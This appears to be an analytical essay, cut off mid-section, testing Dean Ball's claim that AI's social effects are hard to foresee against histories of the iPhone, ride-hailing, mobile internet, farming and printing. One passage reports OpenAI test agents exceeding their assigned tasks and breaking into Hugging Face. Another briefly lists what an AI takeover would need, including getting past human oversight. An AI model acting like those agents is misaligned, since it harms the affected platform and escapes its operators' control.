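# Why the consequences of advanced AI may be hard to foresee, however fast or slow progress is

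## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect that nobody will foresee its largest effects on society. They think these effects are hard to predict because people, firms, governments and AI systems react to a new technology and then to each other's reactions, and they doubt that slower progress in AI would remove the difficulty. The American policy analyst Dean Ball said that "the diffusion of technology in society often carries with it emergent outcomes" in an interview recorded in September 2025 and released that December on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. His example was the iPhone. When it came out in 2007, he said, it was easy to predict that everyone would soon have a web browser in their pocket, and perhaps a little harder to predict good cameras. But he said it would have been "very difficult to predict"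 Uber, people's experience with social media and the presidency of Donald Trump, all of which he treats as in some sense results of the phone.

Ball earned a degree in history and spent about ten years at think tanks and foundations, working largely on state and local policy, before he turned to AI. He then became a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to *Biography*, a page on his website. He left after five months. At the time of the podcast he worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and wrote a newsletter called *Hyperdimensional*. In June 2026 he announced in *That Untravell'd World* that he would join OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on 6 July as Head of Strategic Futures. His team works on catastrophic risk, AI systems that improve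 themselves, the labour market, and the relations between AI companies, governments and society. He still held the post in November, when OpenAI published Ball's (2026) essay *The Silent Consensus*. He made the iPhone remark most of a year before he started the job, but he produced his later writing as an employee of a company with a large commercial stake in the pace of AI progress. He says that nobody at OpenAI approves his newsletter in advance.

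### Terms

An *emergent consequence* is an effect on society that nobody designed and that arises from many people, firms, institutions or AI systems interacting around a technology. Ball uses the phrase more loosely. Under the definition used here, the combined actions of drivers, passengers, taxi firms and city governments after Uber was created count as an emergent consequence, but the company itself does not, because its founders designed it.

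*Emergent behaviour* is anything an AI system, or a group of them, does that its developers neither deliberately trained for nor expected. An earlier form of the idea comes from physics. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, an essay on machine learning, describes the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 argument that a change in quantity can bring unexpected changes in kind.

An incident from July 2026 illustrates both. Hundreds of OpenAI's test agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Ball (2026) wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that the agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks and built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators did not anticipate, which is emergent behaviour. Politicians then reacted. By early September, when Berruezo (2026) interviewed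 Ball in *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, Bernie Sanders in the United States had called for a pause in AI development and Jean-Luc Mélenchon in France had taken up the call. If that reaction reshapes the industry in a way that none of the parties intended, the reshaping will be an emergent consequence. Such a consequence can occur without a machine misbehaving, as in the iPhone case, where the phones worked as Apple meant them to.

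A *downstream effect* is an effect that a technology has through one or more intermediate steps, as when a phone makes an app possible and the app changes a trade. People can plan downstream effects, as when a government pays for rural broadband so that doctors can see patients by video.

*Capability progress* means improvement in what the best AI systems can do, and *diffusion* means the spread of a technology into use by people and organisations. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists four steps: the invention of a method, the innovation that turns it into a product, the adoption of the product, and diffusion in a narrower sense, meaning the changes to procedures, organisations, laws and norms that support adoption. Diffusion in the broad sense includes both adoption and these supporting changes.

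Capability can advance much faster than diffusion. Ball often points out that the American navy has nuclear submarines that it will not retire until the 2050s, whatever software exists by then. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, he said that if someone who thought machines were bound to displace people had heard a description of today's AI systems five or ten years ago, that person would probably have predicted much more joblessness than there now is. The remark, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), is a guess that no survey supports, but it shows how a forecaster could correctly predict what machines will be able to do and still misjudge how they will affect society.

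### Rogue AI and explosive progress

The claim about unforeseen consequences is separate from the fear that an AI system will turn on humanity. Ball told 80,000 Hours that he thinks the odds of that are quite low, though not zero. His main reason was that the most successful conquerors of the modern era are businesses, so an AI that wanted power would do better to create a great deal of economic value than to stage an uprising. In his 2026 essay *2023*, he added that taking over the world requires capital, closely held knowledge, a way past human oversight, and dealing with complex systems whose behaviour even a superintelligence could not compute in advance. The unpredictability of economies and societies is part of why he doubts both that a machine could conquer them and that people can foresee what machines will do to them.

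On the podcast, Ball suggested that AI systems might come to act more like a market than an enemy, whether or not researchers learn to make them do as they are told. Journalists write that "the market" did this or that, and the phrase makes sense because a market has something like incentives, which one can model although nobody wrote them. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, listed this among Ball's "bigger worries" in his written summary, in contrast to rogue AI. Ball has since given more weight to the danger of AI beyond human control, but the iPhone argument does not depend on that danger.

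The claim also does not depend on explosive progress. Some researchers expect that once AI can do nearly all the work of AI research, years of improvement will take only months or weeks. Ball expected AI to speed up AI research, and he gave an 80 to 90 per cent chance of superintelligence within twenty years, with five to ten years more likely. But he thought several things would limit the pace, including a shortage of computing power lasting at least five years, the continued need for people to supply the large hypotheses, and diminishing returns as researchers use up the easier improvements. He also thought that replacing equipment and reorganising institutions would take a long time even with very capable systems, and he rejected stories of overnight takeover for that reason, moments before bringing up the iPhone.

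### The argument in steps

Ball has not laid out his view as a formal argument. The following version is a reconstruction from his interviews and essays, and it is tidier than anything he has written.

1. A technology's largest social effects come from how people and institutions respond to it.
2. Nobody can usefully forecast those responses.
3. Slower capability progress does not remove this obstacle.
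4. Therefore, people should expect large surprises from AI even if progress is slow.

*Where We Are Headed* (Ball, 2025), an essay from March 2025, gives the fullest support in Ball's writing for the first premise. It asks readers to think about offices rather than chatbots and miracle cures. When a chief executive orders a change today, the order passes through layers of managers, some of whom misunderstand it or quietly ignore it. Thousands of AI agents would carry it out immediately. Ball expected firms to reorganise themselves around this, becoming more top-heavy and perhaps more erratic. He has since compared the change to the railways, which people built to move goods and passengers but which, in his account, also helped give rise to the modern managerial corporation.

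The premise describes what has usually been true of technologies, and a single large enough misuse could make it false of AI. If someone used an AI system to design a pathogen and released it, the deaths would be a direct and intended effect, and they might outweigh all the technology's other effects. Ball accepts that malicious use could be catastrophic.

Ball states the second premise more firmly in some places than in others. In the 2025 essay he wrote that the emergent consequences of AI-enabled organisations dealing with one another are, like all emergent phenomena, "impossible to predict in detail". On the podcast he said that he would bet on his view of the future in financial markets, because asset prices are much easier to predict than the "emergent consequences of agents being in the world". He told Mounk, in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, that officials who meet to guess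 at future harms will mostly guess wrong. His example was the European Union's AI Act, which he thinks leaves out much of what American voters now worry about.

"Impossible to predict in detail" is a weaker claim than the second premise, though. A city that knows its traffic will double, but not on which streets, can still set aside land for roads. Ball's decision to take a post that involves forecasting suggests that he holds the weaker view. He wrote in August 2026 that his team's work would need "a great deal of forecasting", and he told Berruezo that the job was to imagine millions of possible outcomes and ask which actions taken now would make the better ones more likely.

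The third premise makes the argument interesting, and it is the one Ball has done least to defend. He comes closest to it in *Where We Are Headed*, where he expects firms to adopt AI slowly ("diffusion is always nontrivial") but still calls its emergent consequences unpredictable. His reason is that they are emergent, and it does not depend on speed. In the essay *2023*, he discusses Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and expect AI's impact to unfold over decades. Ball thinks they would agree that such a technology is "inherently wild and unpredictable" even when it spreads in the ordinary way. He does not say outright in either essay or in the podcast that slowing AI down would leave its consequences as hard to foresee as before, but that seems a fair inference from what he does say.

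One of Ball's later remarks counts against this claim. He told Berruezo that he finds it very hard to imagine his infant son's life at twenty, whereas his own parents, looking ahead from 1992 to 2012, would not have found the future unimaginable. If foresight has become harder within one generation, something that changed in that time must have made it harder, and the pace of technology is an obvious candidate. Yet those years include the iPhone and the arrival of Uber, which Ball uses to show how little anyone could have foreseen. The two remarks are consistent only if his parents were right about some things, such as that most adults would still work for a living, and did not foresee others.

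In the same interview, Ball supported giving governments the means to slow AI development, and he suggested holding back advances for six to twelve months while engineers find better ways to monitor what models are doing. This does not contradict the third premise, because engineers can examine a model in a laboratory but cannot examine society's reaction before it happens. So he thinks extra time is useful for some purposes. The premise also allows for this, since slower progress might help people notice and repair harms that they failed to predict.

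Consequences that are hard to foresee need not be disastrous. Ball expects consequences "good and bad", and adds that history inclines him to expect mostly good ones.

### Four things a forecast can get right

To "foresee" a consequence can mean four different things, and people on both sides of this debate can exploit the ambiguity. A forecaster may foresee a consequence in *kind*, by naming the sort of thing that will happen; in *likelihood*, by giving it roughly the probability that the evidence at the time warranted; in *size*, by judging how many people it will affect and how much; or in *date*. A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. For example, a novelist may describe a device decades early and have no idea whether anyone will build it.

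Ball draws part of this distinction himself. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A year later, in *How I Approach AI Policy*, he explained that he had already suspected models would soon pose new biological and cybersecurity risks, but had not been confident about the timing or the exact nature of the threat.

A partial forecast is more useful the more people can do with it. Cryptographers have good mathematical grounds for thinking that a large enough quantum computer would break most of the encryption in use when Ball spoke to 80,000 Hours. Nobody knew when such a machine would exist, but Ball pointed out that the kind of threat was clear enough for the American government to set standards for new encryption and for Apple to build it into iMessage. The forecast that AI will "transform work", with no further detail, also identifies a kind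 of change, but a school or a pension fund could do very little with it.

Ball's own record shows that someone can predict some of these parts and not others. In September 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2026 or so, malicious people would be using AI to hack computers in ways that ordinary Americans would notice. He declined to guess exactly what they would do. The Harvard Crimson reported that in October 2026 a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites. Ball had the kind of event right and the date about right, and he had left the size open. But in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face with no malicious person directing them, and his prediction had not mentioned anything like that.

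## The smartphone: what was foreseen in 2007 and what was not

Ball's iPhone example is old enough to check. Apple announced the phone in January 2007 and began selling it in June, and executives, reviewers and analysts made many predictions that we can date. People did predict some of the effects that Ball thinks nobody could easily have predicted, and the phone may not have caused some of the others.

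### The phone that Apple announced

Apple (2007) presented the iPhone as three products: a mobile phone, a wide-screen iPod, and a device for email, web browsing, searching and maps. It had a two-megapixel camera and cost $499 or $599. Away from Wi-Fi, it used EDGE, a slow network that predated 3G. It could sense which way up it was, how bright its surroundings were and whether it was near an ear, but it had no GPS.

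The first iPhone had no app store. "The killer app is making calls," Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, told the launch audience, according to the transcript in All About Steve Jobs' *Macworld 2007 9 Jan 2007*. He also promised "the internet in your pocket", so the sales pitch included the pocket web browser that Ball calls easy to predict. But Jobs also allowed for uses he could not name. He complained that rival phones had plastic buttons that nobody could change if a better idea came along six months later, whereas a screen could show whatever controls a new program needed.

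But Jobs did not want outsiders writing the new programs. "You don't want your phone to be an open platform," he told Newsweek that January, because one bad program might bring down a phone company's network. The technology writer John Gruber (2007) thought this silly, since several other makes of phone already ran outside software and no network had collapsed. Jobs repeated his position to the New York Times, and ITPro's *Apple determined to keep control over iPhone software* quoted him as saying that iPhones were "more like iPods than they are like computers".

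Programmers wrote software for the phone anyway, at the risk of disabling it. On 17 October 2007, Jobs changed course and promised outside developers a software kit by February, as Elmer-DeWitt reported in *Steve Jobs* (2007). The App Store opened in 2008, a year after the first phones went on sale. The World Economic Forum's *The iPhone is 10 years old* (2017) lists Uber, WhatsApp, Snapchat and Tinder among the apps that hundreds of millions of people came to use. This fits Ball's argument, since the feature that mattered most for his example was missing at the launch and arrived after a dispute between Apple and its customers. But Jobs's early remarks are better evidence of what he wanted than of what he could foresee, and anyone who had used a rival phone knew that phones could run other people's programs.

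Most well-known forecasts from the time were about whether the iPhone would sell, and Pressman's *iPhone 10th Anniversary* (2017) collects many of them. In November 2006 Ed Colligan, who ran the handset maker Palm, said that "PC guys are not going to just figure this out". In February 2007 Jim Balsillie, co-head of the company behind the BlackBerry, thought it an overstatement to expect a sea change for its product. In June the Harvard professor Clayton Christensen predicted that the iPhone would fail, based on his theory of innovation. The theory held that established firms usually beat a newcomer with a better version of their product, because they have every reason to fight back. Digitopoly's *Clay Christensen on the iPhone* (2012) agreed that his prediction was wrong.

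Some forecasters did better. The analyst Gene Munster advised investors in June 2007 to buy Apple shares ahead of a rise in iPhone sales in 2009, and the shares more than doubled over the next three years. By 2017 Apple had sold over a billion iPhones.

The most quoted of the bad forecasts came from Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, who said in April 2007 that there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning significant market share. Fortune's *Dumb iPhone predictions* (2008) gives a fuller version of the quote, which shows that he thought Apple might get 2 or 3 per cent of the phones sold. Jobs had told his launch audience that he was aiming for 1 per cent in 2008, so the two men roughly agreed about early sales. Ballmer did not foresee how much further sales would grow.

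These forecasts, right or wrong, were about a product and its rivals. Even Jobs, speaking to the New York Times the day before the phone went on sale, compared its likely effect on the mobile phone industry to the Macintosh's effect on personal computers (reprinted in Gruber, 2010). Nobody in these collections mentioned taxis or elections, but the journalists who compiled them were looking for amusing mistakes about Apple and might have left out anything else.

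A better record of what people expected for society comes from a survey that the Pew Internet & American Life Project, a research group, ran with Elon University between December 2007 and March 2008. The organisers asked 578 internet experts whether they mostly agreed with eight scenarios for 2020. According to Elon University's *Experts and analysts assess the future of the internet* (2008), 77 per cent agreed that the mobile phone would be the main internet connection for most people in the world. That was a bold answer, since a 2008 Pew report, reproduced by Poynter (2015), described going online by phone as "still a niche activity" in 2007.

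On the four-part test, the experts foresaw the kind of change, mobile internet, and came close on its size and date. Their judgement of likelihood is harder to grade, because three-quarters of a self-selected group agreeing with a scenario doesn't mean that each of them gave it a 75 per cent chance. One respondent, the writer Howard Rheingold, noted that people in Africa had turned prepaid phone minutes into a kind of currency. He expected newly connected people to think of their own uses for the technology, so he predicted surprises without guessing what they would be.

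### Summoning a car by phone

A ride-hailing company had to know where the passenger and the cars were, take payment, and get its software onto people's phones. It also had to find drivers with cars and spare hours, and get past the officials who regulated taxis.

Five years before the iPhone, Sunil Paul's patent *System and method for determining an efficient transportation route* (Paul, 2002) described much of how ride-hailing now works. A passenger requests a ride from a wireless device with satellite positioning. A computer finds suitable drivers nearby, taking traffic into account, and quotes a price. It sends the request to one driver at a time until one accepts. The passenger gets updates on the car's arrival and can rate the driver afterwards. The system charges a credit card and credits the driver with all or part of the fare. Paul also considered auctioning drivers to the highest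 bidder. He later assigned the patent to Sidecar, a ride-hailing company that competed with Uber and closed in 2015.

He was not alone. Dickerson (2004) patented a way of directing passengers and vehicles in real time with mobile phones, satellite positioning and computers in *Communications and computing based urban transit system*. Dickerson (2009) wrote in *Five Ways Technology can Transform Transportation*, published that December, that a smartphone such as a BlackBerry or an iPhone was generally the only hardware such schemes would need.

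Londoners could already hail a cab by phone in 2003. The Register's *Mobiles hail London cabs* (2003) describes Zingo, a service owned by the manufacturer of London's black cabs. When a customer rang, the system located the phone and the free taxis near it, then connected the caller to a driver, for £1.60 on top of the fare. The owner hoped to have about 3,000 of London's 20,000 cabs on the system by the end of the year, but The Independent's *Taxi phone service costs hit Manganese Bronze* reported that only about 700 drivers had signed up and that the launch had cost £5.5 million. With so few cabs on the system, passengers had little reason to ring, which gave other drivers little reason to join. Hailo, a later London app, avoided this problem by signing up hundreds of drivers before it opened to the public, as DW's *Taxi app wars* explains.

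By early 2007, a well-informed observer could have pointed to phones with satellite positioning (though Apple's lacked it), card payment, and streets full of cars carrying only a driver. The missing piece was an easy way for a small company to put software on millions of phones. That October, Apple promised to open its phone to outside developers.

The regulators' response was harder to predict. Many American cities limited the number of taxis by issuing a fixed number of permits, called medallions, that owners could rent out. Brad Ideas' *Do taxi monopolies make sense in the high-tech world?* cites a study in Manhattan in which two of every five cars that stopped for a street hail were car services with no right to pick up passengers that way. Enforcement was clearly patchy, but how a city treats individual drivers is a poor guide to how it will treat a large company that openly ignores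 the permit system. San Francisco and California officials ordered Uber, then called UberCab, to stop in October 2010. It changed its name and carried on, and in September 2013 the state's Public Utilities Commission created a new legal category for companies of its type. Anyone predicting Uber's spread would have had to predict this sequence of moves, which is the part of the story that best fits the definition of an emergent consequence.

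So Paul and Dickerson foresaw the kind of service ride-hailing would be. Someone who knew about Zingo in 2007 could still sensibly have given the idea a low chance of success, and Uber's later success does not make that estimate a mistake. Nor does it take a clever forecaster to explain the miss on size. According to London Museum's *Hailing the history of London's black cabs*, the number of private-hire vehicles in London (Uber's cars and other firms') rose from 49,900 in 2013 to 89,600 in 2023, while licensed black cabs fell from 22,200 in 2013 to 16,847 in February 2025.

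Paul described the machine in detail, but he was also wrong about one of its main social effects. He expected the service to replace many private cars and ease congestion in cities. Erhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, estimated that weekday traffic delays in San Francisco rose by 62 per cent between 2010 and 2016, and would have risen by only 22 per cent without ride-hailing.

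### Mobile internet and politics

In the Pew and Elon survey, 56 per cent of the experts rejected a scenario in which the internet had made people more tolerant by 2020, and 32 per cent accepted it. Don Heath, a former head of the Internet Society, wrote that "polarization will continue" and that people at the extremes would become less tolerant of their opposites. Jim Horning, a computer scientist, expected online tribes and a more fragmented world. Elon University chose these comments because they were provocative and noted that they did not represent majority views. Still, some experts had warned of political division within months of the iPhone's release.

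The best evidence that mobile internet did change politics concerns trust in government. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries, from 2008 to 2017. Networks reached some regions earlier than others, so they could compare how opinion changed as coverage grew. In the average region, 39 per cent of the population gained access over the decade. That lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 per cent, and raised the share of people who thought the government corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77 per cent.

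Richer or more restless regions might have got 3G sooner, which would bias the comparison, so the economists also used differences in how often lightning strikes. Frequent strikes cause power surges that make networks more expensive to run, so coverage spreads more slowly in stormy regions for reasons that have little to do with politics. This method gave the same result. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change when 3G arrived. The older 2G networks, which carried little beyond calls and texts, did not reduce approval of governments.

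The effect appeared only where the state did not censor the internet. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval. Guriev and colleagues conclude that the effect arose partly because people learned about real corruption, but they could not systematically test how much false stories contributed.

They also examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies. A decade of 3G expansion in the average region reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. These election results are European, so they do not show that 3G helped Trump win, although the larger fall in trust among rural and less educated people might suggest it. The findings also concern 3G networks, which the original iPhone could not use.

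Studies of the American vote suggest otherwise. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2018), in *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome*, used national election surveys going back to 1996. Among the groups least active online, the Republican share of the vote was as high in 2016 as in earlier years, or higher. If the internet had won Trump his votes by persuading its users, one would expect the reverse.

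Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, estimated that 10 per cent more Twitter users in a county lowered Trump's share of the vote by about 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020. Their estimate relies on the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2007, where Twitter gained a burst of early users. Those users' home counties went on to have more people on Twitter for reasons unconnected with the counties' politics. The economists suggest that Twitter's mostly liberal content turned some moderate voters against Trump.

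Neither study rules out Ball's link. Both compare groups or places within the United States, so they would miss anything that affected the whole country at once. Television and newspapers carried Trump's Twitter posts to people who had never opened the site, and that attention may have helped him win the Republican nomination. Fewer than 80,000 votes across Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin then decided the general election. With a margin that small, many things were probably necessary for the result, including the candidates' travel schedules. The iPhone would be only one of them, and Facebook and Twitter both existed before it did.

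Heath and Horning were partly right about the kind of political effect, although falling trust in corrupt governments is not the same as polarisation. Neither gave a probability, a size or a date more exact than the survey's 2020. Researchers have not established that Trump's presidency was an effect of the phone, so it cannot properly be used to test whether the phone's effects were foreseen.

### Social media and mental health

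Ball also mentioned "what we've experienced with social media", which for many people means its effect on the young. Worry about this is older than the smartphone. *Internet Paradox* (Kraut et al., 1998) followed 169 people in Pittsburgh through their first year or two online and found that heavier use went with more loneliness and depression. A later follow-up of the same people found that most of the harm had faded.

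One of the strongest causal studies since then is Braghieri, Levy and Makarin's *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to other American colleges in stages. Using a national health survey, the economists compared how students' answers changed at colleges that had just received Facebook with how they changed at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, which they estimated was roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Students also became more likely to say that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The economists thought the most likely reason was that Facebook led students to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

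Selective colleges tended to get Facebook first, so the method assumes that their students' mental health would otherwise have changed in parallel with that of students at other colleges. The larger dispute is over how widely the result applies, since it comes from college students using an early Facebook on computers, before the iPhone existed. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in mental illness among teenagers in the 2010s. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replied in *Nature* that most studies find small or mixed associations, and that young people who are already unwell may use social media differently. Vuorre and Przybylski (2023) compared Facebook's spread with well-being in 72 countries and found no sign of widespread psychological harm. Facebook could have harmed students at these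 colleges and still had a negligible average effect across whole countries.

Kraut and colleagues had therefore identified the kind of harm nine years before the iPhone. Nobody can yet check a forecast of how large the harm would be, because researchers still disagree about its size.

### Judging old forecasts with the answer in hand

People who know how a story ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, told different groups that it had ended in different ways, and asked them to judge how likely each possible ending had been, as if they did not know the outcome. Each group tended to give the ending it had been told a higher probability than people who had been told no ending gave it.

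Readers can easily make this mistake with Paul's patent, which looks prophetic now because Uber exists. Someone searching for forerunners of Uber will find it and pass over thousands of patents for services that never succeeded, although nothing distinguished it from those patents in 2007.

Ball's example has the opposite weakness. It makes technology look less predictable than it is, because he started from striking events, which are often the ones few people expected, and worked back to the phone. This method leaves out the duller effects that people saw coming.

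The Pew and Elon survey avoids both problems, because its organisers wrote down the scenarios before anyone knew the answers. The experts were right about phones, and the 60 per cent who doubted that strict copyright controls would prevail were broadly right too. But 55 per cent also agreed that by 2020 most well-equipped internet users would spend part of their waking hours in virtual worlds or with digital overlays on the real one. This did not happen in anything like the form described. None of the eight scenarios dealt with transport, elections or mental health. The survey could measure only how well experts judged the possibilities that its organisers had thought of.

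The disputes over Trump and mental health complicate Ball's use of these examples, because he cannot call an effect an unforeseen consequence until someone has shown that it was a consequence. But they also support his view that consequences are hard to foresee. Economists with survey data on hundreds of thousands of people, and more than a decade of study, still disagree about what phones and social media did. A forecaster in 2007 would have needed to settle those questions without any of the data.

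## Farming, printing and fossil fuels: slow change, foreseen and unforeseen

The smartphone changed daily habits within about ten years, so its history cannot show whether more time would have helped people foresee more of its effects. Testing Ball's third premise, that slower progress does not remove the obstacle to foresight, requires examples of slower change. Farming took thousands of years to replace hunting and gathering. The printing press took decades to change European religion, and people have burned coal on an industrial scale for more than two centuries. Scientists forecast the main side effect of burning coal and oil rather well, but nobody is known to have done the same for farming or printing.

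### Farming and health

Ball told 80,000 Hours that farming had left people worse off than hunting and gathering, judging by their nutrition, bone density and height, and that this lasted a very long time. In his account, landowners came to rule the people who did the backbreaking work on their land. He sees a possible parallel in a future where AI systems do most mental work, a few people live off rents and everyone else has little to sell. He said that he was no expert and that scholars dispute this account of farming, but that he found the evidence persuasive.

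Most of that evidence comes from skeletons. Children who go hungry or are often ill tend to be shorter as adults, so archaeologists use height as a rough guide to childhood health. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining height in 14 analyses of populations on several continents. The usual explanation, which *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* sets out, is that early farmers faced a greater risk of famine, ate a narrower range of nutrients and were exposed to more infections in their permanent settlements.

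Height also depends on genes, and the migrants who brought farming to much of Europe may have been genetically shorter than the hunters already living there. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two causes. They assembled 167 European skeletons, between about 38,000 and 2,400 years old, with both DNA and a height estimate from the long bones. They compared each person's estimated height with the height predicted from their genes, using a score that adds up the small effects of many gene variants on height in modern Europeans. Relative to this prediction, people of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were on average 3.82 centimetres shorter than the people before them. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4 per cent of the time.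 The gap gradually closed in later populations.

The result is uncertain. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for each person's overall ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 centimetres, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12 per cent of the time. They consider this adjustment too severe because it partly counts the same genes twice. But the genetic score accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in height, so it could easily have missed inherited differences between hunters and farmers. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia*, another study of ancient DNA, found that genetically predicted height dropped sharply when farming arrived. Also, only 23 of the 167 skeletons in the Marciniak study came from before the Neolithic.

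Skulls and teeth can carry marks of childhood illness or hunger, but this evidence is inconclusive. Of the 18 Neolithic people whom Marciniak and colleagues could check fully, 14 had at least one such mark. So did 12 of 13 people from the Bronze Age, when height had largely recovered.

Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues also question the timing in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (2023). They compared 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions and found that in some places people became shorter before anyone there farmed. In the Levant, men's height began to fall about 20,000 years ago, long before farming, and levelled off once farming was established. In China, where people domesticated millet and rice independently over thousands of years, body size stayed roughly the same.

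Smaller bodies need not mean worse lives, either. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, a study of the central Mediterranean, suggests that women in farming societies had children closer together, and that energy which might have gone into growth went into reproduction. We can't easily tell from thigh bones whether that made anyone worse off, and we can't use bones to test Ball's claim about landowners.

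The evidence still supports a modest version of his claim. The first farmers in much of Europe were probably shorter than the people before them, and poor health in childhood was probably one reason. If so, the harm lasted a long time. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), a study of 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe, describes a gradual recovery over 6,000 years.

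But farming is not evidence that prediction fails, because as far as anyone knows nobody was trying to predict its consequences. Stock and colleagues date the heavy use of wild grain in the Levant to around 14,500 years ago, larger settlements with stored grain to 11,000 years ago, and fully established farming to 9,000 years ago. Over those 200 or so generations, nobody ever chose between a hunting society and a farming one. A family deciding whether to sow more grain was thinking about the next winter, and people without written records could not have noticed a loss of four centimetres in height spread over centuries. By the time anyone might have noticed, farming fed more people than hunting could have, so many of them would probably have starved if they had gone back.

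So farming was an unplanned change, which is how Ball himself sometimes describes technology. He told 80,000 Hours that people lost control of technology 200 years ago, or 50,000 if he wanted to be provocative. On the third premise, the farming case shows only that a slow change can harm people without their noticing. We can't tell from skeletons whether they could have foreseen the harm if they had tried.

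### What the Church wanted from the press

Printing is a better test, because the people who paid for it knew what they wanted it to do. Johannes Gutenberg built the first European press with movable type in Mainz in about 1450. By 1500, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press, and printers had produced nearly eight million books. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012) describes the Catholic Church as one of the printers' biggest early customers. The Church ordered papal decrees, works of popular piety, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, documents granting relief from punishment for sins. Churches damaged in war needed new service books, and many monasteries invited printers in.

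Printers set up where people already bought books, first in the big trading cities and then in the university towns. Most of what they printed was religious and in Latin, so for the first few decades the press mainly produced more of what scribes had been copying by hand.

In 1517 Martin Luther, a professor at Wittenberg, published his objections to indulgences and other Church practices. Between then and 1520, his 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies. He often wrote in German so that ordinary people could follow him. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2023), in *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*, found that religious printing in the vernacular rose sharply right after 1517, in Catholic cities as well as Protestant ones, and that non-religious books followed a similar pattern. The printing press, which had mostly been used for Latin, thus helped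 to spread a religious revolt that in turn helped to move German publishing away from Latin.

Historians have long argued about how much the press contributed to the Reformation. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, whose classic history celebrates printing, called it a "ridiculous thesis" that the press produced the Reformation. Its effect is hard to isolate because cities that took up printing early may also have had more readers, or more independence from princes, and might have turned Protestant without a press. Rubin addressed this by using each city's distance from Mainz. Printers spread outwards from there, so nearer cities tended to get presses earlier, for a reason that had no obvious connection with their religious leanings.

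By this method, a city with a press by 1500 was 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530 than a city without one. The difference was 43.6 points in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. The journal version (Rubin 2014) summarises the finding more cautiously, as at least 29 points by 1600.

The estimate would be wrong if distance from Mainz affected religion other than through printing. It may have, because Luther's Wittenberg is only about 250 miles from Mainz, and Rubin found that the Reformation had a geographical pattern apart from printing. Still, it is hard to explain all of such a large effect that way. Rubin also mentions another cause, the Ottoman threat to central Europe, which pushed the pope and the emperor into concessions to the reformers.

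The press also seems to have made cities grow. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) found that cities where printers set up in the 1400s grew 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities, although the cities with printers had not been growing faster before. Dittmar too used distance from Mainz as a check. Part of his explanation is that printers sold merchants hundreds of manuals on arithmetic, bookkeeping and currency exchange. The first known printed mathematics book, published in Treviso in 1478, was for young people going into trade.

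The benefit stayed local because books were heavy and spoiled in the damp. Carriage and insurance for 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Workshops also brought scholars, merchants and craftsmen together in one place. A printer could have foreseen that merchants would buy an arithmetic book, and evidently some printers did. Printing's effect on the growth of whole cities was harder to see, even afterwards. Economists who looked for effects of printing on overall productivity or income per head have found none. Dittmar detected the effect on city growth only by comparing cities, four centuries later.

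The 67 years between Gutenberg's press and Luther's protest give some reason to doubt that slower change would bring better foresight. By 1480 presses were in use almost everywhere in western Europe, so the Church had nearly four decades to observe a mature technology. The press mostly served it well during those decades, which made that experience a misleading guide to the next fifty years. Foresight might not have saved the Church anyway. Rubin thinks it would have struggled to suppress printing even if it had wanted to. Many of the universities, which gave printers a dependable market, were outside its control.

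### Tufekci's list of recurring errors

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton University, argues that mistakes about new technologies follow a pattern. She used the printing press as an example in her 2025 keynote at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference (AI and Society Lab at Princeton, 2025, *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025*).

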